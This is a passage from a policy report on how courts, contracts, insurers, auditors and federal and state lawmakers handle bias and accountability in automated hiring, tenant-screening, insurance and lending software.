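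The plaintiffs' biggest problem is a precedent, *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). The Ninth Circuit held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, although lenders used its software to evaluate borrowers' credit data. The court reasoned that Fannie Mae did not provide the software for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports. Eightfold can make a similar argument if it only processes what an employer gives it. The most important factual dispute in the case is therefore whether Eightfold adds information of its own, as the plaintiffs allege.

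Even a successful lawsuit might recover little money, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act's fixed damages require a willful violation. In *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company does not act willfully if it follows a reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Until an appeals court decides how the Act applies to hiring scores, vendors can argue that their reading was reasonable.

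Employers could also fairly complain about the number of reports. An employer that rejects 590 of 600 applicants partly because of their scores would have to send 590 reports and wait before closing the files. Software could send the reports at little cost, but the employer would then have to deal with the replies.

### Why SafeRent settled and CoreLogic won

Tenants have taken two suits against screening companies much further. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, filed in Massachusetts in 2022, Black and Hispanic renters challenged a tenant-screening score that they said relied heavily on credit history and ignored housing vouchers. If a voucher pays $1,400 of a $2,000 rent, the tenant owes the landlord only $600 a month, so a score that ignores the voucher can overstate the risk of missed rent. The plaintiffs alleged that the score harmed Black and Hispanic applicants more than others.

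SafeRent argued that landlords, not SafeRent, decide who gets an apartment, but in July 2023 the judge let the main discrimination claims continue. The Fair Housing Act's ban on making a home unavailable because of race does not apply only to landlords, so the tenants did not need an agency theory like Mobley's.

The parties settled for $2.275 million, and the judge gave final approval in November 2024. About $1.175 million went to the renters and $1.1 million to their lawyers for fees and costs. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for applicants with vouchers unless outside experts have validated the score for those applicants. SafeRent denied wrongdoing, maintained that its scores were lawful, and said that litigation is slow and expensive.

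*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* began in 2018. Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son, Mikhail, to move into her apartment. CoreLogic's CrimSAFE product flagged his record to the property manager as disqualifying, and the manager refused. The record was a shoplifting charge that prosecutors later dropped. As in the SafeRent case, an early ruling let the housing claims against the vendor go ahead. After a trial, the judge ruled for CoreLogic on those claims in 2023, though she found that it had violated the Fair Credit Reporting Act in handling Arroyo's request for her son's file.

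Landlords using CrimSAFE chose which kinds of offenses to screen for and how many years back to look, and the software searched for matches. That resembles the spreadsheet in Lin's order. SafeRent, by contrast, designed its score and chose the factors in it, so landlords could not remove the ones the tenants objected to.

The CoreLogic plaintiffs had to prove a disparate impact at trial, and the judge found that statistics about the general population did not show how CrimSAFE affected actual applicants. The SafeRent plaintiffs settled before trial, so their settlement does not show that they would have won. CoreLogic is the more useful warning for applicants suing Workday, because a theory that survives a motion to dismiss can still fail for lack of data about the people the software screened.

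### Suits over insurance claims

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients with private Medicare plans allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long they would need care after leaving the hospital. They allege that it then cut off payment based on those estimates, despite their doctors' advice. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide. The plaintiffs allege that patients win more than 90% of appeals, though that figure may not reflect the accuracy of denials that nobody appealed.

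The judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law displaces state rules on the same subject. He let the patients continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract and its duty of good faith. They argue that their policies promised that clinical staff or physicians would make coverage decisions, so the question is whether people or a program made them. A policyholder can enforce such a promise without showing discrimination, but an applicant for a job or a loan usually has no such contract.

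*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in 2023, concerns a simpler system that compares diagnosis codes with procedure codes and sends mismatches to doctors to deny in batches. The news organization ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Cigna said the system does not use AI and speeds up payment for routine claims.

The amount a patient can recover depends partly on who provides the coverage. People insured through private employers generally have to sue under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, which allows them to recover the benefit and sometimes legal fees. A patient who is denied $12,000 of rehabilitation and never walks properly again can sue for the $12,000 but not for the injury. An insurer that loses therefore pays roughly what it would have paid by approving the claim.

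In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in December 2022, Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, alleged that the insurer's software sends Black customers' home damage claims for extra scrutiny, which delays payment. She initially relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, in which Black homeowners more often reported extra paperwork and longer waits. State Farm denies discriminating.

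In September 2023 the judge allowed one Fair Housing Act claim, over unequal terms and services, to continue and dismissed the others. The survey helped the case survive this stage, when judges ask only whether a claim is plausible. The survey cannot show whether software caused the delays, since customers would have given the same answers if adjusters who distrusted Black customers had caused them. The case concerns an area that state insurance regulators have barely addressed.

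### Time, money and proof

None of the main suits filed before 2024 has produced a judgment that software discriminated.

| Suit | Filed | Software | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreLogic | 2018 | Criminal-record screening for landlords | Vendor won the housing claims after trial, 2023 |
| SafeRent | 2022 | Tenant score | $2.275 million settlement, 2024 |
| State Farm | 2022 | Sorting of homeowners' claims | One housing claim survived dismissal, 2023 |
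| Workday | 2023 | Ranking and screening of job applicants | Hearing on group status in March 2027 |
| UnitedHealth | 2023 | Prediction of how long patients need care | Contract claims survived dismissal, 2025 |

The CoreLogic case took five years to reach a judgment. By the time Lin holds her hearing, the Workday case will be four years old and the court will still be deciding who may sue together. Vendors may have replaced the disputed software by then, and a worker it screened out in 2021 will have taken another job or given up looking.

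Few people would pursue such a case alone. Suppose software deprived the welder of a one-in-ten chance at a job that paid $10,000 a year more, and the welder would have kept it for three years. The expected loss is $3,000, far less than a statistical expert would charge. Title VII reserves compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination, so a worker who proves only disparate impact can get back pay and a court order. Lin held in 2025 that applicants need not be qualified to seek an order stopping a discriminatory practice, but noted that their qualifications could affect their right to damages.

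Group suits make small claims worth pursuing, but they also make causation harder to prove. Workday says each employer decides whether to turn on its features and whom to reject, so its role would have to be judged job by job. If Judge Lin agrees, most of the 15,000 claims will be too small to pursue individually. If she keeps the group together, the possible damages will be large enough to push Workday toward a settlement whether or not its software is biased. Defendants object to that pressure with good reason, though their objection would be weaker if courts could see the test results first.

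Such suits are also still rare. Reuters, in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), reports that experts blame the complexity of the technology and the fact that applicants don't know employers use it. Private suits do not depend on an agency's priorities, but they require someone to suspect the software and a law firm willing to spend years on the case without pay.

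### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

A company can often avoid class actions by putting an arbitration clause with a class waiver in its terms. The customer or worker agrees to take any dispute to a private arbitrator, and to do so alone. In *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld such agreements between employers and workers. An employer can include one in its online application, so applicants may give up the right to join a class action before the software has scored them.

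The Court had already rejected the argument that a waiver is invalid if it makes a claim too expensive to bring. In *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), it enforced a waiver even though merchants showed that the necessary expert analysis would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, while one merchant could recover at most $38,549. Proving statistically that software is biased likewise requires expert work that costs far more than one claim is worth.

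Many credit card agreements and some auto loan contracts contain arbitration clauses. The CFPB wrote a rule in 2017 that would have barred class waivers in many consumer finance contracts, but Congress repealed it before companies had to comply. Federal law prohibits mandatory arbitration in home loans, and several states restrict it in insurance policies. Applicants usually sign no contract with the vendor, so a suit against it is harder to block, although some vendors try to rely on the employer's or landlord's clause.

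Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, and the arbitrator can award the same damages. Lawyers have also filed thousands of individual claims at once, which can cost a company millions of dollars in arbitration fees. But arbitration is usually private, so if an arbitrator found that a lender's model was biased, the finding would help one borrower, and the next would have to prove the bias again.

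Arbitration clauses do not bind public agencies. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the EEOC can seek back pay and damages for a worker who had agreed to arbitrate. Workers who have signed such agreements therefore depend more than other workers on the EEOC, which has stopped bringing disparate-impact claims.

### What settlements change

Most suits that survive early motions end in settlements, which can change how software works faster than a judgment would. SafeRent's settlement applies nationwide, although the renters who sued were in Massachusetts. Under it, the company must have outsiders validate a score before using it on voucher holders, which no federal regulation requires.

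The settlement's restrictions bind only SafeRent and expire after five years. A rival company can still sell a score that ignores vouchers, and a landlord who no longer gets SafeRent's score can still read an applicant's credit history and refuse them for the same debts. Because the parties settled, the court never decided whether the score was discriminatory, and the plaintiffs' experts did not have to defend their analysis in public. Renters who sue a screening company next can cite the 2023 ruling that let the case continue, but they will have to gather their own evidence.

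## The case for contracts, audits and liability insurance

Supporters of private ordering want firms to set the rules for AI among themselves through contracts, audits and insurance. SafeRent's settlement is a contract, and firms can agree on similar terms before software has harmed anyone. For example, an employer could refuse to buy software that ranks job applicants unless the vendor tests it on older applicants every year and shares the results.

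Supporters' best argument is that a contract can put the duty to test on the vendor, which built the software, rather than on a deployer that rarely knows how it works. The same contract works in Mississippi and in Colorado, and the two firms can improve it at the next renewal, whereas Colorado's legislature took two years to replace its 2024 act.

Contracts can also cover mistakes that discrimination law does not. A vendor could promise that its software will read employment dates correctly in 99% of résumés, and refund part of the fee if accuracy falls below that. The employer would not have to prove bias to enforce the promise. Insurance commissioners have little power over vendors, but they already ask insurers to seek audit rights in their vendor contracts.

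Liability insurers have a financial motive to prevent harm. An insurer that covers employers against discrimination suits loses money when hiring software is biased, so it has reason to ask about the software before selling a policy and to charge careless employers more. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because explosions cost it money. Massachusetts adopted the first statewide boiler rules about forty years later.

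### The terms vendors offer

In 2025 the city of Chandler, Arizona, signed Workday's *Universal Main Subscription Agreement* (2025), the company's standard terms for the United States and Canada. Chandler also signed an addendum for public bodies, which overrides the agreement where the two conflict, and Workday's product terms can add details. The main agreement is still a good guide to what a large vendor of hiring software offers.

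| Term | Why a deployer would want it | What Workday's main agreement provides |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | To know which uses the vendor has designed for | The customer may not break the law or depart from the documentation |
| Testing and audit | To learn whether the software treats groups differently | Audit reports tied to Workday's security program, which the customer must keep confidential |
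| Data | To have records if someone sues | The customer owns its content, and Workday may use it only to provide the service |
| Model changes | To retest when rankings may shift | Workday will not materially decrease the overall service |
| Warranty | To get a remedy when the software fails | The service will work materially as documented, with no promise that it is free of errors |
| Liability cap | To recover losses the vendor caused | Usually 12 months' fees, or 24 months' for breaches of confidentiality, security or privacy |
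| Indemnity | To have the vendor pay if an outsider sues | Workday covers intellectual property claims |

Workday's *The Universal Framework* says that outside auditors test the controls protecting customers' data. Those audits don't show an employer whether the software is biased, because software can keep résumés secure and still rank older applicants too low. The agreement also bars customers from reverse engineering the service, except where the law requires it. An employer that submitted hundreds of paired résumés, identical except for the graduation year, might have to argue that this was ordinary testing, not reverse engineering.

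Ownership of data has mattered in court. In the Workday lawsuit, the magistrate judge held that the company did not control its customers' applicant data. But Maatman and colleagues report that some employers the plaintiffs subpoenaed had told them to get the data from Workday. A contract clause requiring the vendor and the employer to keep applicants' scores and hand them over on request would prevent this, but neither has much reason to propose one.

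The cap probably matters most to an employer that loses a lawsuit. Suppose an employer pays Workday $150,000 a year, settles a bias claim for $900,000 and spends $300,000 on lawyers. Workday's agreement counts settlements and legal fees as recoverable damages if they result directly from Workday's breach, and Workday promises to comply with the law in performing the contract. An employer that proved such a breach could therefore recover some of its $1.2 million loss, but usually no more than $150,000. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, willful misconduct or fraud.

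These terms are better than many. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* used data from the contract-rating firm TermScout to compare AI vendors' contracts with ordinary contracts for online software. Only 17% of the AI contracts guaranteed that the product would perform as documented, compared with 42% of the ordinary ones. Only 17% committed the vendor to follow all applicable laws, compared with 36%. A third offered indemnity for intellectual property claims. Workday's agreement has all three terms. Mack also found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38% capped the customer's. The sample covers AI vendors in general, so vendors of hiring or lending software may differ.

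Vendors defend weak warranties by pointing out that AI output is probabilistic. That is a good reason not to guarantee a correct answer every time, but it does not explain why they could not promise an error rate, as manufacturers of physical parts routinely do. Mack suggests warranties tied to specific performance measures, under which the vendor would retrain the model or give a credit against fees if the software falls short.

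Some contracts instead shift risk to the customer. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, notes that customers may have to indemnify a vendor for claims arising from their use of generative AI, including unlawful use. Customers who buy more expensive enterprise plans can get higher caps on the vendor's liability and lower caps on their own. A landlord with twelve apartments is unlikely to buy such a plan or have a lawyer read the standard contract. Other contracts do not mention AI, and TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* raises the question of how to rate a contract that does not say whether the vendor may train on a customer's data.

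### Colorado's limits on shifting the blame

Without a contract, a deployer may have no way to make its vendor pay part of a judgment under federal law. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII has no federal right to make a union pay a share, even if the union was also to blame. The same reasoning would probably protect a vendor. A contract that shifts the whole loss to the vendor may be unenforceable. In 2010, a federal appeals court refused to let an apartment owner recover from its architect everything it had paid to settle claims under housing and disability law, because an owner that could pass on the entire cost would have less reason to obey those laws.

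Colorado's 2026 law addresses the same problem for state claims. Section 6-1-1707 applies when someone sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws over a decision that software materially influenced. Both the developer and the deployer can be liable, and the court divides fault between them according to each one's part in the violation. If the welder proves age discrimination and wins $100,000, and the court finds the vendor 70% at fault, the vendor owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000. The section does not make either firm liable for the other's share unless existing law does, so the welder may not collect the vendor's share if the vendor is bankrupt.

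The developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for, but any one of these is enough. A vendor might try to avoid responsibility by writing in its manual that recruiters must read every application, then blaming an employer whose recruiter reads only the top 50 of 600. If the vendor's advertisements show recruiters working down from the top of the ranking, that instruction should not protect it.

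A Colorado statute voids any indemnity clause that makes one firm pay for the other's own acts of discrimination under state law. A vendor can no longer require employers to cover state-law damages caused by the vendor's model, and an employer cannot require the vendor to cover damages caused by the employer's choices. The one exception allows a developer to be indemnified if it gave its customers the required documentation and a deployer used the software in a way the developer never intended.

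When each firm pays for its own share of the liability, an employer facing a lawsuit has good reason to bring the vendor into the case and demand its test results, whereas a fully indemnified firm has little interest in who was at fault. The vendor, in turn, will want to show what the employer did with the rankings. Their dispute could give the applicant evidence that neither firm would have volunteered.

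The ban does not cover federal claims, though, and it leaves other commercial terms enforceable. Colorado also allows firms to insure against these losses.

The same law requires developers to notify deployers of certain software updates within a reasonable time, a term that small deployers rarely get in their contracts. The duty covers any update that the developer knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect the software's output, including a change in default settings. An employer that tested version 5 for bias needs this notice because its results may not apply to version 6. Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer directly that they exist.

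The maker of a general-purpose language model may avoid all of this. Colorado does not treat a company as a developer if someone builds its component into decision software without the company's actual knowledge. So a company whose model ranks a hospital's nurses is safer if it never asks how the hospital uses the model.

### What liability insurers now exclude

For years, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers paid for losses involving it as they would for any others. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), it ended because a single AI error can repeat thousands of times before anyone notices, and because insurers have little loss history on which to base prices.

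In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes if generative AI gave rise to it |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
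| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

These forms probably matter less for consequential decisions than the publicity suggests. General liability policies usually already exclude employment disputes. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, also defines generative AI as a trained system able to "create content or responses". A language model that writes résumé summaries fits that definition. Insurers and policyholders may have to litigate whether a model that returns only a score of 2.5 out of 5 has created a "response".

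Other exclusions are much broader. According to Jones Day (2026), the insurer Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that covers any system generating "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". That description fits almost every tool discussed so far, including a 1990s credit-scoring model if a court decides that the model infers its output from data. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another exclusion that applies to claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the policyholder.

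Employment practices liability insurance usually covers suits over hiring. *AI exclusions split the EPL market as hiring bias litigation advances* (Snape, 2026) reports an estimate by Lucas Roberts, a broker at Burns & Wilcox, that absolute AI exclusions appear in about 10% of that market. Travelers, a large insurer, told Snape that the vast majority of these policies do not distinguish between discrimination by people and by AI, and that there are not yet many AI claims. Roberts warned that under an absolute exclusion, an insurer could refuse a claim if the lawsuit alleged at any point that AI was used to discriminate. This could affect applicants as well as employers, because a plaintiff's lawyer who blames the software might cut off the insurance money that would have paid for a settlement.

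The exclusions are spreading more slowly than some in the industry expected. The co-founder of Testudo, which sells separate AI cover, predicted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that 95% of insurers would adopt the Verisk forms immediately. In August 2026, an attorney quoted in Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, was still describing a rise in insurers' filings for permission to use them. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found that in September most insurers were silent on AI and there was no clear standard for what they cover. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has criticized broad exclusions for creating "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could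 Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

An insurer that excludes AI from its coverage has no stake in whether the software is fair, so the argument for insurance as oversight depends on insurers that keep the risk and investigate it. Some seem to be doing so. *California's new AI restrictions raise fresh questions for EPLI* (Snape, 2026) reported in October that underwriters of employment policies were paying more attention to vendor contracts and human oversight. Testudo, by contrast, advertised that its policy would involve no invasive or time-consuming audits, which makes the policy easier to sell but less useful as supervision. It also declined at first to insure companies that develop or customize generative AI for sale.

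Cyber insurance is the most encouraging precedent. Insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies about twenty years ago and then sold separate coverage for it. After heavy losses from ransomware, many refused to insure companies that did not use multi-factor authentication. But a hacked company bears much of the loss itself, so it wants the protection its insurer demands. When software wrongly rejects a tenant, the tenant bears the loss, and the landlord's insurer pays only if the tenant sues and has a good claim.

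Insurance also affects what a vendor's indemnity is worth, and the law firm Honigman questions the value of one without adequate coverage behind it. A start-up with $2 million in the bank and an absolute AI exclusion in its professional policy cannot pay a $10 million judgment, even if it has promised to cover it.

### Audits and California's SB 813

An audit could give deployers, insurers and applicants evidence from a source other than the vendor, but it is difficult to decide what auditors should check. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organization should manage AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. A certificate shows that a vendor has those processes, but not that its software selects older and younger applicants at similar rates. New York City's required bias audits come closer to measuring that, though they can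 leave out age.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors (CIO Dive, 2026). SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing these organizations, including for conflicts of interest and false statements in their audit reports.

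No company has to hire one of these auditors, and the final version of the bill gives those that do limited legal benefit. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, having had an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so the court decides how much weight to give it. The April 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). This would have been a strong reason for companies to seek certification, but an applicant rejected by a certified system could have lost a good claim because an auditor had missed the problem.

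California's SB 813 lets a company pay its auditor market rates as long as payment does not depend on the result, but it does not change who picks the auditor. When auditors go easy on clients, it is usually because they hope to be hired again, and the payment rule does not address that. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a violation as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

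The public will also learn little from the audits. Each designated organization must report annually on its standards, methods, governance and funding, but the law does not require it to name the systems that failed.

### The people outside the contract

An applicant is not a party to the contract between the employer and the vendor, and courts generally let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to benefit them. That leaves enforcement to the employer, which may have no reason to act. Suppose the vendor promised to read 99% of employment dates correctly. The employer that overlooked the welder hired someone else and probably never noticed the mistake. Even if it did, it would struggle to show that the mistake cost it anything.

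Small deployers get some benefit from the bargaining of large ones. If a national retailer insists on bias testing before it buys a ranking tool, the vendor may fix the model for every customer, including a bakery that accepted the standard terms. This helps only with problems that a large customer cares about and that lie in the shared model, not with a bad setting that the bakery chose itself.

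Contracts, audits and insurance also depend on the law they are supposed to replace. Firms negotiate over who pays for discrimination because courts can make someone pay, and insurers ask about bias for the same reason. Since the CFPB removed the effects test from its credit rules, lenders have had one less reason to ask vendors to test for unintended bias.

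## The case for one national rule

A vendor may sell the same software for ranking job applicants to an employer in Denver and to one in a state with no law on automated decisions. From January, only the Denver employer will owe rejected applicants an explanation. Some people who object to that difference want Congress to give every applicant rights at least as strong as Colorado's, while others want Congress or the courts to stop Colorado from creating those rights.

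The two camps can sound alike, but they differ on how much protection Congress should enact in place of the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). President Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace "50 discordant State ones". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

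### Federal bills on decisions about people

Two Democratic bills would regulate consequential decisions nationwide. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and have reintroduced it several times, most recently in 2025. It would direct the FTC to require large firms (generally those with more than $50 million in annual revenue or data on more than a million people) to assess the effects of software they use in decisions on jobs, credit, housing and insurance. The firms would have to try to reduce any serious harms they found and send the FTC summaries. Such assessments could reveal gaps in selection rates that notices to individuals cannot. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the act, and state laws would remain in force.

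The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would prohibit developers and deployers from using algorithms in ways that cause an unjustified disparate impact, require independent evaluations, and let injured people sue. It would restore the disparate-impact protection in lending that the CFPB removed in 2026, and it would cover hiring vendors whether or not a court considers them an employer's agents.

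Neither bill has come to a floor vote. A broader privacy bill came closer in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2. It would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and preempted most state privacy laws. California officials objected that it would weaken their state's law, and House leaders never brought it to the floor.

Many legislators also doubt that one statute can suit every industry. In December 2024, the House's bipartisan AI task force, which Obernolte co-chaired, recommended rules for particular sectors and uses (Center Forward, 2026). Colorado offers some support for that view, since its legislature had to write separate terms for several industries.

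### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the closest existing model for a single binding law. It classifies as high-risk any software that selects job applicants, influences promotions or dismissals, evaluates a person's creditworthiness, or assesses risk and sets prices in life and health insurance. It does not list auto insurance, home insurance, or tenant screening, although it covers tenant-screening software that produces a credit score.

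Most of the duties fall on the vendor. It must manage the product's risks, examine its data for bias, document how the software works, build in logging and human oversight, and make the software appropriately accurate. A vendor of hiring, credit or insurance software checks its own compliance before sale, with no outside auditor. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the software, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when the software is used in decisions about them. Lenders and life and health insurers must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it, but private employers generally need not.

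Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. The welder whose twelve years of experience became two would benefit earlier, because the vendor would have had to test the software's accuracy before selling it. Neither Title VII nor Colorado's law requires such testing. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

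In 2026, the EU postponed these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards that vendors were supposed to follow were not ready. Congress can therefore draw on the Act's detailed design but not yet on its results. A single rule can also leave room for stronger ones. Under the Act, member countries may keep or adopt laws on employers' use of AI that are more favorable to workers.

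### The campaign to stop state laws

Congress has twice declined to block state AI laws when it had not agreed on a federal replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

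Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He gave three reasons for acting against state laws: a patchwork of rules is hard on start-ups, some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and some regulate beyond their borders. The only example he named was Colorado's 2024 act, which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

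That objection has some force against rules on a credit model that predicts defaults accurately, because narrowing the gap between groups could make its predictions worse. It is weaker in hiring. When a model scores applicants lower for an early graduation date, the score is a guess about how well they would work, and a law that discourages the guess does not falsify anything.

The order directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and to make states on the list ineligible for certain leftover broadband money. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. The Commerce Department had not published its list by late April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and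 colleagues, 2026).

An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would. He told them not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or state governments' own use of AI. Hiring, lending, housing and insurance are not on that list, and the order gives people no new rights in those decisions. Before Trump signed it, Representative Doris Matsui and other members of Congress called the plan an "unprecedented, sweeping effort" to strip states of their power to protect residents (Matsui, 2025). Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* accepts that a uniform framework is a sensible goal, but warns that threatening preemption before Congress has a replacement could create gaps in regulation.

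### xAI's suit against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general over the state's 2024 AI act. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims on four grounds. Under the First Amendment, xAI accused Colorado of trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as Law360's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) quotes the complaint. It also alleged that the act regulated companies outside Colorado, that key terms were too vague, and that the act denied equal protection by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

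The Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Relying only on equal protection, the department argued that liability for unintended disparities pushes companies to adjust their software by race and sex, and that the law's diversity exemption openly permits discrimination. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, accused states of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (Justice Department, 2026).

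The exemption was easier to challenge because it treated some intentional discrimination as lawful. The argument about unintended disparities is broad enough that it would also threaten Title VII's disparate-impact rule. The claim about regulating other states is probably the weakest. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales even though it mostly affected farmers elsewhere.

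No court has ruled on any of this, because Colorado replaced the act in May. How much Washington contributed to the change is debatable. An analysis on LexBlog attributes the changes mainly to business pressure and the governor's working group, and says that the order and the lawsuit sped up the final negotiations. National Law Review notes that the new law makes many of xAI's claims moot by dropping the duties on algorithmic discrimination. Those duties were also the focus of the federal complaint.

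xAI could still argue that the new law's notices and explanations compel speech. Courts usually give states more room to require companies to disclose plain facts about their own products. A federal judge in California had already refused to suspend that state's law on disclosing training data at xAI's request, and xAI's appeal was pending in April.

The lawsuit may matter most for its effect on enforcement. On April 27 the court approved the parties' agreed pause in enforcement, which covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. Under the order, xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general may not investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request.

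Suppose Colorado adopts its rules on December 20, 2026, xAI files its motion on January 17, 2027, and the judge rules on May 31. An employer that ignored the welder's request for review in March would face no penalty from the attorney general, even if Colorado won. The order does not limit this protection to xAI, although Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as a promise not to enforce the act against xAI. By mid-November 2026, xAI had not filed its motion.

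### What the House draft would displace

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which mainly concerns the most powerful AI models. Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as a disaster that kills or injures more than 50 people, and hire licensed auditors. For three years, the draft would also preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. DLA Piper explains that "development" means what a developer does before deployment, and that laws on later activity and generally applicable laws would survive.

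Most of the state laws on consequential decisions regulate the firm that uses the software, so they should survive.

| State or city rule | Who must comply | Likely effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's notices, explanations, correction and review | Deployer | Survives |
| New York City's bias audit | Employer or employment agency | Survives |
| California and Illinois rules on employment discrimination | Mainly employers | Survive |
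| Colorado's insurance law | Insurer | Survives |
| Colorado's duty to tell customers about training data and known limits | Developer | Uncertain |
| California's public summaries of training data | Developer | Preempted, according to Trahan's office |
| A future state law requiring vendors to test for bias before sale | Developer | Probably preempted |

It is unclear whether Colorado's rule on training data would survive, because it resembles the California law that Roll Call lists among the laws that would be preempted, except that the information goes to customers instead of the public. If a court struck down the developer's duty, the explanations that rejected applicants receive would probably contain less information, because employers depend on vendors for much of it. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also raises the question of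 where development ends and deployment begins. For example, a vendor that retrains its ranking model every month while employers are using it is doing both.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, claims in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026) that the draft "would freeze state laws protecting kids, workers, and consumers". That overstates the draft's effect on the laws in the table. But the group's president, Brad Carson, has a fair point that the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. States could not make vendors test hiring software before selling it, and the new federal audits would cover catastrophic risks, so nobody would have to check whether the software ranks older applicants too low.

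### What differing state laws cost

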